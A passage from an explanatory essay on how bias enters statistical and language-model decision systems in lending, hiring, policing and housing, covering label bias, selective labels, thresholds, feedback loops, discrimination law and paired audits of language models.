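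*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of underrepresentation and label bias. The researchers damaged the training data from seven datasets in controlled ways and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. One task was to predict who earns more than $50,000. When trained on intact data, the model recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8 percentage points. The gap was 9 points after the researchers removed 80% of the women and 21 points after they removed all of them. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners also produced a gap of 21 points.

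False labels did the most damage when the other inputs revealed a person's group. In an employment dataset where those inputs revealed race only weakly, the gap grew only from 5 to 9 points, even when every employed person in the disadvantaged group was mislabeled. This fits the mechanism, because a model has to tell the groups apart to score one of them lower.

Ceccon and colleagues suggest that leaving a group out altogether may be better than including it with slightly biased labels. The gap was smaller without the group in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation across repeated runs. They have stronger evidence that representation matters less than people assume. Even in photographs of skin conditions, removing all the dark-skinned patients widened the gap only from 9 to 11 points. Under-representation seems to matter mainly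 when a pattern learned from one group fails for another, which researchers have to check for each task.

When an under-represented group gets worse decisions, the usual legal claim is disparate impact or indirect discrimination, because everyone faces the same model but it works less well for some.

### Measurement error in the inputs

Inputs can be less accurate for some groups than for others, even when the labels are right. A pulse oximeter, the clip that measures blood oxygen through a fingertip, is less accurate on darker skin. According to research that Li and colleagues cite, it missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. They discuss the device as a source of labels, but hospitals can also feed its readings into a model that identifies patients who need urgent care. If the model raises an alarm for readings below 90%, it will miss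 a patient whose true level is 88% but whose reading is 91%.

An input may also record how often people see a doctor instead of how ill they are. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify patients who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who seldom use it.

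Errors that average out to zero can still do damage. Suppose recent immigrants have short credit histories, so that half the variation in their credit scores is noise. The best estimate of an immigrant's true score is then

group average + ½ × (recorded score − group average).

Short credit histories can make a group's scores so unreliable that an applicant who scores 40 points above the group's average should count as only 20 points above it. If the bank requires 30 points above that average, it will refuse this applicant and accept an equally creditworthy one whose long credit history makes the score reliable. The group's most creditworthy members are harmed most. This is a form of statistical discrimination, and it can occur even if the two groups are equally creditworthy on average.

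Unlike label bias, faulty inputs show up in accuracy tests if the labels are sound and the developer tests each group separately. Better instruments or additional information, such as rent payment history, would address the cause. More records of the same kind help only if the model can learn that a reading means something different for one group, which requires the protected trait or a proxy for it.

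Faulty inputs usually lead to disparate impact or indirect discrimination. A developer can correct for them by using the protected trait, but that correction may itself be disparate treatment or direct discrimination.

### Selective labels

A bank has no repayment labels for the applicants it refused, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Employers face the same problem because they never find out how rejected applicants would have performed. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but remain hidden from outcomes that never occur, such as the repayment of a loan that was refused.

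Suppose a bank used to approve men who earned over £20,000 and women who earned over £40,000. Its records contain no women with incomes between those amounts. When a woman earning £30,000 applies, the model has to extrapolate, either from men with her income or from women who earn more. Nothing in the data shows which is right, so the model could overestimate or underestimate her risk. The old thresholds can also make women look safer than men, because the women the bank approved had higher incomes. If loan officers made exceptions for a few women they knew to be reliable, the model might underestimate the risk for other women at that income.

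*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) analyses real lending data in which applicants from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of all applications but 19.7% of those funded. The lender could observe defaults only among funded loans, so the researchers had to generate artificial outcomes to test their methods on all applicants. They concluded that developers must account for the missing labels both when they build a model and when they evaluate it.

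Testing a model only on approved borrowers is easy but can mislead. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that a fairness guarantee for the people a bank selected may not hold for everyone who applies, especially if the bank's earlier choices were biased. A developer can instead train a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, but its predictions depend on assumptions that the bank cannot check against its own records. The surest remedy, though it costs money, is to approve some randomly chosen applicants whom the bank would normally refuse and see whether they repay. Making more loans under the old selection rules would not provide this information.

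Claimants usually challenge selective labels as disparate impact or indirect discrimination. They can at least compare approval rates, which do not depend on the missing outcomes.

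## How bias enters through modelling choices and use

Even with accurate and representative loan records, a bank can build a model that treats one group worse than another. Developers must still decide what the model should optimise, how detailed its inputs should be and where to set the cut-off for approval, and the people who use the model make further choices.

### The objective

Training minimises some measure of error, and the developer chooses how much each kind of mistake counts. Suppose a bank blocks payments with a high estimated risk of fraud, and loses £200 on each fraud it misses and £2 in staff time on each payment it wrongly blocks. To minimise its expected losses, it should block every payment with a fraud risk above 2/(2 + 200), or about 1%. If it also counted £18 for the customer's trouble, the cut-off would rise to 20/220, or about 9%. If recent immigrants often send money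 abroad and these transfers carry an estimated risk of 3%, the bank would block all of the transfers under the first objective and none under the second, using the same data.

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, warn that a fraud model tuned only to avoid missed fraud can turn away a disproportionate number of people from a protected group. They extrapolated from research on lending and did not measure the effect in fraud detection.

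Overall accuracy can be a poor objective too. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. For people released in 2019, its predictions were right 71.5% of the time, yet it missed 84.3% of those who returned to prison within five years. Only 29% returned, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right about 71% of the time.

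The researchers trained a replacement that gave equal weight to errors on people who returned and people who did not. Its accuracy was lower, at 64.6%, but it missed only 17% of those who returned. It also wrongly flagged 43% of those who stayed out, compared with RisCanvi's 5.2%. The largest gap in missed cases between groups defined by age, sex and nationality fell from 15 percentage points to 5.9. The new weighting does not explain all of these differences, because the replacement also had about ten times as much training data.

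The choice of target variable can also introduce bias. A lender that predicts profit instead of default may charge more to people who are unlikely to shop around. If women in its market compared fewer offers than men, they would pay more than men with the same risk of default.

### Inputs that describe one group in less detail

A bank might record 200 occupations for employees but put everyone who is self-employed into a single category. Some of the self-employed have a default risk of 4% and others 16%, but the model gives them all the average, 10%, and so overestimates the risk of the safer ones. If one ethnic group is more often self-employed, the bank will misjudge more of that group's creditworthy members. Barocas calls this "unintentional redlining", after the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. He asks whether the cost of better information can justify assessing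 some people less accurately than others.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the problem in American mortgage lending. They linked credit reports for 50 million people to property records and demographic data. For rejected applicants, they checked whether they later defaulted on another debt, such as a car loan. A widely used credit score was about 7% worse at ranking minority applicants by risk, and 9% worse for those on low incomes.

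Blattner and Nelson then tested whether the scoring method or the underlying data caused the difference in precision. Training a separate model for each group barely reduced the difference, and neither did giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training. Differences in the credit files, such as having few loans or a short history, explained about half of it. They estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. That estimate comes from an economic model of how lenders decide, so it's less certain than the measured difference in precision.

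### One model for groups with different relationships

Aggregation bias occurs when developers fit one formula to groups in which the same input predicts different outcomes. Suppose a bank predicts default from whether an applicant has recently changed jobs. In group A, people who have changed jobs are more likely to default, but in group B, many people do seasonal work and change jobs every year without missing a payment.

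| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers in the data | 900 | 100 |
| Share who recently changed jobs | 30% | 80% |
| Default rate after a job change | 15% | 8% |
| Default rate without one | 5% | 8% |
| Average default rate | 8% | 8% |

The two groups are equally creditworthy on average, and every record is correct. Among the 350 people who changed jobs, 270 come from group A and 80 from group B, so the single model estimates their risk as (270 × 15% + 80 × 8%)/350, or 13.4%. For everyone else it estimates 5.1%. With a cut-off of 10%, the bank refuses 30% of group A and 80% of group B, although it should have accepted everyone in group B, because the actual risk of those it refused is only 8%.

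Adding more records from group B would change the error without removing it. If the data contained 900 people from each group, the estimate for job-changers would fall to 9.9%. The bank would then approve everyone, including the members of group A whose true risk is 15%. A correct model has to give job changes a different weight in each group, so it needs the protected trait or a proxy for it as an input.

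It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models, which would have corrected aggregation bias, but these helped little. However, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found that a single model misjudged some groups at an American online lending platform. They examined 79,251 loans from 2019, using race and sex estimated from borrowers' details. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the same inputs, without race or sex. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women.

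Lenders' profits fit this result. Lenders earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk. When the researchers added race and sex to their model, its estimates matched actual default rates in every group. Under the new model, approval rates would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 3 points for Black borrowers.

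A single model can therefore both favour and harm historically disadvantaged groups. Overall accuracy would not have revealed either error, since the standard measure rose only from 0.665 to 0.667 when the researchers added race and sex. Coots and colleagues suggest that groups may differ in something the inputs leave out, such as whether relatives can help with a payment, so the cause may not be aggregation bias in the strict sense.

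### More flexible models

Traditional credit scoring adds up weighted inputs. Newer methods, such as those that combine many decision trees, can also detect when an input matters only in combination with others. This usually improves accuracy, but the benefits may be uneven.

Suppose a simple model predicts a 10% risk of default for everyone in an income band. A more flexible model predicts 6% for people with steady earnings and 14% for those with irregular earnings. If three quarters of the white borrowers in the band have steady earnings but only a quarter of the Black borrowers do, average predicted risk falls to 8% for white borrowers and rises to 12% for Black borrowers. Both averages are more accurate than the simple model's 10%, but they introduce a gap between the two groups.

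Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, looked for this effect in American mortgages. They predicted default with traditional and machine learning models, then used a simple model of the credit market to estimate the resulting interest rates. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning, and differences in interest rates grew both between and within racial groups.

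A flexible model might change lending outcomes by combining permitted inputs to work out a borrower's race, or by finding real relationships between those inputs and default. Fuster and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the second mechanism, so removing proxies for race would probably leave most of the effect in place.

Other credit studies found less worrying results, though they measured different things. Bono, Croxson and Giles (2021), in *Algorithmic fairness in credit scoring*, simulated the same switch for 800,000 British borrowers and compared accuracy and error rates by gender, race, health and deprivation. Some groups fared worse than others under the traditional model, and machine learning "neither exacerbates nor eliminates" the differences. In the United States, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, found that a more flexible model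 predicted default better in both richer and poorer neighbourhoods but left a large gap between them.

These findings are consistent with *Predictably Unequal?*. In the income-band example, a flexible model is more accurate for both groups but also widens the gap between their predicted risks, and so between their interest rates. A lender that compares only error rates before and after switching models could miss this wider gap.

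### Where the threshold falls

Two lenders can use the same model and produce very different gaps in approval rates between groups. Under the loan tool's break-even rule, a lender approves applicants whose predicted risk of default is at most 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the loss on a default divided by the gain on a repaid loan. The approval rates below are invented, and the impact ratio is group B's approval rate divided by group A's.

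| Loss per default (λ) | Highest risk accepted | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 40% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 9 | 10% | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 20% | 90% | 81% | 0.90 |

The value of λ depends on the business. According to Meursault and colleagues, a typical credit card lender with low-risk customers may need six good accounts to cover one bad account, while a lender to riskier customers may need about three.

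Meursault and colleagues set λ at 4 and chose the threshold that maximised a hypothetical lender's profit. At that threshold, the lender approved 90% of the people who would repay and 29% of those who would default. Among people who would repay, the chance of approval was 91% outside lower-income areas and 85% inside them. Neighbourhood income is not a protected trait, so this is evidence about how thresholds work, not about racial discrimination. A lower threshold for the poorer areas closed the gap and reduced the lender's profit by about 0.6%, but Meursault and colleagues doubt that American lending law would permit it.

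### Many equally accurate models

Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Suppose two models assess the same 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B, and both are 90% accurate. One model could make 50 errors in each group, while the other makes 20 in group A and 80 in group B.

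Such differences can arise by accident. Training often involves random choices, such as the order in which the program processes the records. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, note that repeating the training with a new random starting point can change the gap in selection rates while accuracy stays much the same. This matters in law because an equally good model with a smaller gap can count against the one a company chose.

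How much the models disagree depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If *r* of *K* models misjudge a person, *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. Ten models that are each 90% accurate never disagree if they all misjudge the same people. If each person is misjudged by exactly one model, 9 of the 45 pairs (20%) disagree about that person.

Singh and Castillo compared 78 similarly accurate models for Catalonia's prisons. Two models picked at random gave the same answer for 91% of people, even though their weights varied widely. But for about 30% of the people released in 2019, at least one model's answer differed from the rest. Most of these people were close to the cut-off. The researchers had selected models with similar gaps between groups, so their result mainly concerns arbitrary treatment of individuals.

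*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* includes an audit of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS produced larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any model in the set of models that performed about as well. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that conflicting predictions fall disproportionately on minorities. Deploying one model without considering the alternatives is still a choice, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that developers commonly do this.

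### New populations and staff overrides

Error rates that developers measure during testing may not hold for the people the model is later used to assess. The replacement model for Catalonia's prisons wrongly flagged 26.1% of the people in its training data who stayed out of prison, all of whom were released between 2010 and 2014. Among people released in 2019 who stayed out, it wrongly flagged 43%. The largest gap between groups in this error rate fell from 30.1 percentage points to 2.5, though in another setting it could have grown. Some of the change may have occurred because the model fitted its training data too closely, but a regulator who saw only the first set of figures would still have underestimated the later error rate and overestimated the later gap.

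Organisations also use models for purposes their developers did not intend. Blattner and Nelson point out that landlords, insurers and employers rely on credit scores, which are designed to predict default. Someone who is refused a mortgage because of a thin credit file can then be refused a flat or a job for the same reason, particularly where many firms buy the same score.

Staff can introduce a gap between groups even when the model has none. Suppose a model approves 60 out of 100 loan applicants in each of two groups, and loan officers then reverse 12 of the 40 refusals in group A and 4 of the 40 in group B. The final approval rates are 72% and 64%, a gap that an audit of the model alone would miss. Human review can help in principle, but the doctors in the American hospital study corrected only a little of the skew in their system. Singh and Castillo cite research in which both experts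 and laypeople tended to overestimate the risk of reoffending.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop forms when a model's decisions shape the data that developers use to retrain it. A small simulation of predictive policing shows the steps:

1. Two districts have the same amount of crime. By chance, police records show 52 crimes in district A and 48 in district B.
2. The program predicts more crime in A, so the police send the day's patrol there.
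3. The patrol finds and records five crimes. It would have found five in B as well, but no officers were there to record them. The totals are now 57 and 48.
4. The police retrain the program on the new records and send the next patrol to A again.

After 30 days, the records show 202 crimes in A and 48 in B. District A accounts for 81% of recorded crime but still only half of actual crime. If most of its residents belong to an ethnic minority, they face far more stops and arrests than people in B who behave the same way.

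The outcome depends on how the police use the predictions. If they divided patrol time in proportion to recorded crime, A would receive 52% of it and supply about 52% of new records, so the original error would persist without growing. Reports from residents would help, because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. With five reports a day from each district, proportional patrols would bring the records back towards equality. Even with these reports, sending every patrol to the district with more recorded crime would push A's share towards two thirds.

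Singh and Castillo warn that tools that predict reoffending from arrests can create the same kind of loop. Instead of arrests, they counted people who received a new prison sentence and began serving it. Blattner and Nelson describe a loop in lending that they call "credit score hysteresis". People with little access to credit end up with thin credit files, which make their later scores less precise and their next application harder to assess.

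### Which choices a claimant can challenge

Coots and colleagues explain that a claimant bringing a disparate impact claim in the United States must identify a specific policy or practice that produces a statistically significant gap. A threshold, the use of a particular input, and the decision to apply a credit score to job applicants are all easy to identify. A rule that lets staff override refusals could also qualify. If staff use it to favour one race, the claim against them is one of disparate treatment, even if the model is neutral.

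A model's objective may also be open to challenge. Coots and colleagues report that courts in lending cases have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for a disparity. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal court in Massachusetts rejected the argument that "market forces" justified worse loan terms for African American borrowers. Under this reasoning, a lender that uses a model to charge more to people who don't shop around would have a weak defence. But Coots and colleagues knew of no case that had applied the reasoning to algorithmic pricing, and such a case is less certain now that the federal credit regulator has withdrawn from disparate impact.

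Aggregation bias and excess flexibility are harder to isolate because they are properties of the whole formula. In employment cases under Title VII, a court may treat a decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. EU and British law use the broader phrase "provision, criterion or practice", which could cover a scoring model as a whole. A claimant would do better to challenge the decision to deploy a model than the random starting point used to train it, since nobody adopted the starting point as a policy.

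Each step in a feedback loop can look reasonable. Someone from district A could challenge the rule that sends every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, but would need evidence from outside the police records to show that the two districts had equal crime.

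## Language models as decision-makers

The banks and employers in the earlier examples trained models on their own records. They do not need to do this with a large language model, because its developer has already trained it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and then to follow instructions. An employer can paste in a job advertisement and a CV and ask whether to interview the applicant.

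This employer has no labelled training data to check for prejudiced labels or too few women. Bias can still enter through the developer's training text, later training on human judgements, and the prompt and documents that the employer supplies.

### How a general model acquires bias

A model that learns to predict words also learns what people tend to write about different groups. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models pick up prejudice against speakers of African American English from web text, including parodies of the dialect. Genuine examples are scarce in training data. According to research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate share of them, and the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents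 in major training collections.

After this first stage, developers adjust the model through post-training, often by having people compare pairs of answers and rewarding the model for producing the kind they prefer. This reduces openly racist output, but it also changes how the model treats applicants. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares models before and after post-training. Before post-training, the models slightly disfavoured Black applicants and favoured women. Post-training raised hiring results for both groups and lowered them for applicants over 40. The drop for older applicants was more than twice as large as the gain for Black applicants. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that post-training strengthened an advantage for female and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled candidates.

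A model's older stereotypes can survive post-training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), the odds that a model would assume a worker was a woman rose to 2.31 times the original model's after one stage of post-training and 3.14 times after the last, but the model still associated the same occupations with each gender.

The wording of an employer's job advertisement can also affect a model's output. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in a vacancy. When the advertisement used coded exclusionary language, Black personas of both sexes had the lowest scores, at about 6.8 out of 10. A careers assistant built on such a model might steer Black users away from a vacancy because of how the employer worded it.

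### The paired audit

To test for bias, researchers give a model the same file twice, changing only a signal of group membership, such as the name. Economists developed this method by sending employers fictitious applications. If everything else is identical, a different answer must come from the changed detail or from randomness in the model's output. Researchers limit this randomness by making the model always choose its most probable answer.

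Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a large audit of this kind. They took 6,006 real American job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each, with a distinctively Black name on one profile and a distinctively white name on the other. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap in interview rates was therefore

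(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers would split about evenly. The actual split of 953 to 443 is far too uneven to be chance. The gap is also close to the one human recruiters produce. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

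### CV ranking and dialect in 2024

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is one of two studies from 2024 that shaped the view that language models disadvantage Black applicants. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They added names to 554 CVs, used the models to compare the CVs with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% of CVs closest to each description. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test that compared the two.

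The result depended on which names Wilson and Caliskan used. In the main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black male names, to mirror the American population. When they chose equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have been responding partly to how common a name was, which would still disadvantage applicants with rare names.

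Hofmann and colleagues tested whether language models judge people by their dialect when race is never mentioned. They inserted each of 2,019 tweets in African American English, and its translation into standard American English, into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities the models gave to next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than they did speakers of standard American English. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when those words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard American English.

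When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 and the version of GPT-3.5 they tested gave only positive descriptions. Human feedback had improved these answers without clearly changing the associations with dialect. The trials were artificial, since courts don't convict people on the basis of a tweet, but an employer could give a model an applicant's covering letter or social media posts. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) still found bias against tweets in the dialect, and more of it when the model compared both versions directly.

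### Hiring audits since 2025

Simple audits can miss bias that appears in realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first tested hiring decisions using short prompts with instructions not to discriminate, and found gaps of less than 2 percentage points between groups of applicants in four open models. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black applicants. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three leading commercial models. These disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

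Every gap Karvonen and Marks found favoured Black applicants over white applicants or women over men. They suspected that the talk of diversity on Meta's page was the cause, but removing it made little difference. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either trait, so an employer who read it would not have seen the bias.

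Instructions were unreliable, so the researchers edited the model's internal calculations. They found a direction *u* in those calculations that separated Black from white applicants, or men from women, and replaced each internal state *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*,

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far the state lies along that direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Every applicant then has the same value along *u*. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, usually with little loss of general ability.

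In the audit by Gao and colleagues, only GPT-3.5-turbo, the earliest of the 14 models, favoured white names. The 13 later models showed either no clear gap or an advantage for Black names of up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men in a different task, salary estimation. They gave five models twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. However, the descriptions differed as well as the names. Men might be "decisive" and women "empathetic", because the researchers wanted to imitate how people describe candidates. In a smaller test with identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the model played an ordinary recruiter,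 but in only one when it played a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no difference in how newer models treated demographic groups. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. Applicants with Black names had a possible advantage of 0.047 points on a five-point hiring scale, and the gap in shortlisting was about 0.2 percentage points. These results are encouraging, but the study used only 12 basic profiles in each field and signalled race and sex only through names.

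### Lending and housing

Mortgage applications contain subtler signals than names. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model received each application twice, once as recorded and once with its neighbourhood figures replaced by those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

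Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often than the white-neighbourhood version. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications with the white neighbourhood's figures. Telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics did not reliably narrow the gap, and some anti-bias instructions widened it.

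The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in its decisions but usually gave more reasons for refusing the minority version. Applicants rely on these reasons to decide what to fix before applying again. Real lenders had refused all the applications, so the gaps could be smaller among typical borrowers. The prompt also stated the neighbourhood's minority share, which a lender could leave out, though an address would convey some of the same information.

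*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 model on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with Black and white names. The model approved both groups at similar rates, but its internal calculations distinguished them, and the difference grew as it processed the application. It had therefore kept the racial information without using it in its ordinary decisions. Adding the internal difference back at a sensitive stage, multiplied by up to 40, could reverse nearly all decisions in one direction but few in the other. This shows that the information could affect a decision, but such a large intervention is poor evidence that it would do so in normal use.

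In housing, the main concern is steering, or directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of race. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to recommend ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between how often a model recommended a ZIP code and a given group's share of its residents. A value of 1 would mean that the higher the group's share, the more often the model recommended the ZIP code.

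For each group and city, at least one model steered buyers towards areas with more people of their own race, and adding housing preferences usually increased the number of models that did so. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 directed Black buyers with families to majority-Black areas on the South Side, often with high poverty and unemployment. They sent other buyers with the same needs mainly to the North Side. In Houston, however, models stopped steering Black buyers towards Black areas once the prompt included preferences, and some steered them away.

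Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, gave three newer models a fixed list of 120 real New York listings and asked them to choose the best for a particular renter. Of 48 comparisons between identities, 47 showed no significant difference, and the other slightly favoured renters who disclosed a housing voucher. The advice was still often poor. For 39% of the recommendations, the list contained a cheaper flat that was closer to work and had at least as many bedrooms. Lo warns that the result does not extend to open-ended search, where a model can draw on its associations with neighbourhoods. Lo's study used a different task and newer models than Samad and colleagues' did, so comparing the two cannot show which change explains their different results.

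### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | Signal | Decision | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Name | Ranking CVs | White and male names |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Dialect | Jobs, convictions | Speakers of standard English |
| Karvonen and Marks | Name, college | Interview | Black and female applicants |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Interview | White and male in 2023; later none, or Black and female |
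| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns, wording | Salary | Men |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Hiring, credit, triage | No clear difference |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighbourhood figures | Mortgage | Mostly white neighbourhoods |

The age of the model explains part of this. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks, and all 22 of the gender biases it detected favoured women. It suggests that developers may have overcorrected in post-training, but notes that a clean test would compare the same model before and after post-training. The comparisons in *Monocultural Biases* and *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* come close to this test and support the overcorrection explanation for race and sex. The evidence for a turning point after 2023 is weaker because Gao and colleagues tested only one model from that year.

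Model age cannot explain all the differences between audits, because Llama-3.1-8B favoured different groups in different audits. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, it favoured Black names more than any other model tested did. In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, it refused applications from minority neighbourhoods much more often than those from other neighbourhoods. The audits differed in task and in how they signalled race, with names in the first and a neighbourhood statistic in the second, and either difference could have reversed the result.

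An audit's result also depends on which outcome it measures. A model might invite more women to interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them. The choice of comparison can hide an effect too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same CVs with and without names. One model marked down an underqualified candidate when the CV had a name, whether male or female. An audit that compared only men with women could have missed this.

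Finally, the format of the question can influence the answer. Vohra and Ravikiran tested an earlier finding that models favoured minorities when rating requests for charitable aid one at a time but penalised some minorities when ranking requests side by side. They found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage, but candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect at least comparable to any difference they measured between groups. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake this effect for racial bias.

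### Different treatment without anyone's intention

Suppose an employer's model accepts a CV under a typically white name and rejects the same CV under a typically Black one. If a recruiter did this, it would be a clear case of disparate treatment. But the employer may have told the model to ignore race, and the developer may have trained it to do so, in which case neither intended the result.

This is a problem for an American claimant who has to prove intent. *Manhart* helps only partly, because people decided to put sex into the pension formula, whereas nobody decided that the hiring model should give weight to a name. The claimant could reply that the employer chose a tool that treats people differently by race, and that an applicant is no better off for being rejected by a model instead of a person. This argument is stronger if the employer keeps using the model after seeing the audit,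 though the employer could know about the effect without wanting it.

European and British law covers the case more easily, because direct discrimination there does not require a bad motive. The employer could still dispute whether the model responded to race or to something else the name suggests, such as social class.

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent, but it requires different evidence. If the model invites 50% of white applicants and 48% of equally qualified Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.96. American employment guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this gap would look minor. Yet among 100,000 Black applicants it would mean 2,000 fewer interviews, and a paired audit could show that the applicants' names caused the difference.

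A model that prefers Black or female names still exposes an employer to discrimination claims, because American law protects white and male applicants too. The same model may also expose the employer to claims from older or disabled applicants.

Housing law has long used a similar test. Fair housing organisations send an agent pairs of people who differ only in a protected trait, and systematic differences in how the agent treats them count as evidence of discrimination. An audit of a housing assistant works the same way, but the claimant must still establish who is responsible for the assistant's recommendations. Courts are beginning to face such questions in hiring. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims against Workday, a supplier of screening software, to proceed. The claimants allege, but have not yet proved, discrimination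 against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### What an audit proves about a system in use

A well-run paired audit is strong evidence that a name or other signal changed a particular model's output, given a particular prompt and set of files. It is much weaker evidence about a commercial product, which may search a database, filter the results and rewrite the user's question before passing anything to the model. Staff may also override the model's answer. Lo tested models directly because, when a finished product omits a flat, an outsider cannot tell whether the search or the model left it out.

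An audit also doesn't measure the gap in selection rates among real applicants. A model could give the same answer to both members of every pair and still select 50% of men and 30% of women because it rewards unbroken employment. An employer needs its own selection rates to find this gap.

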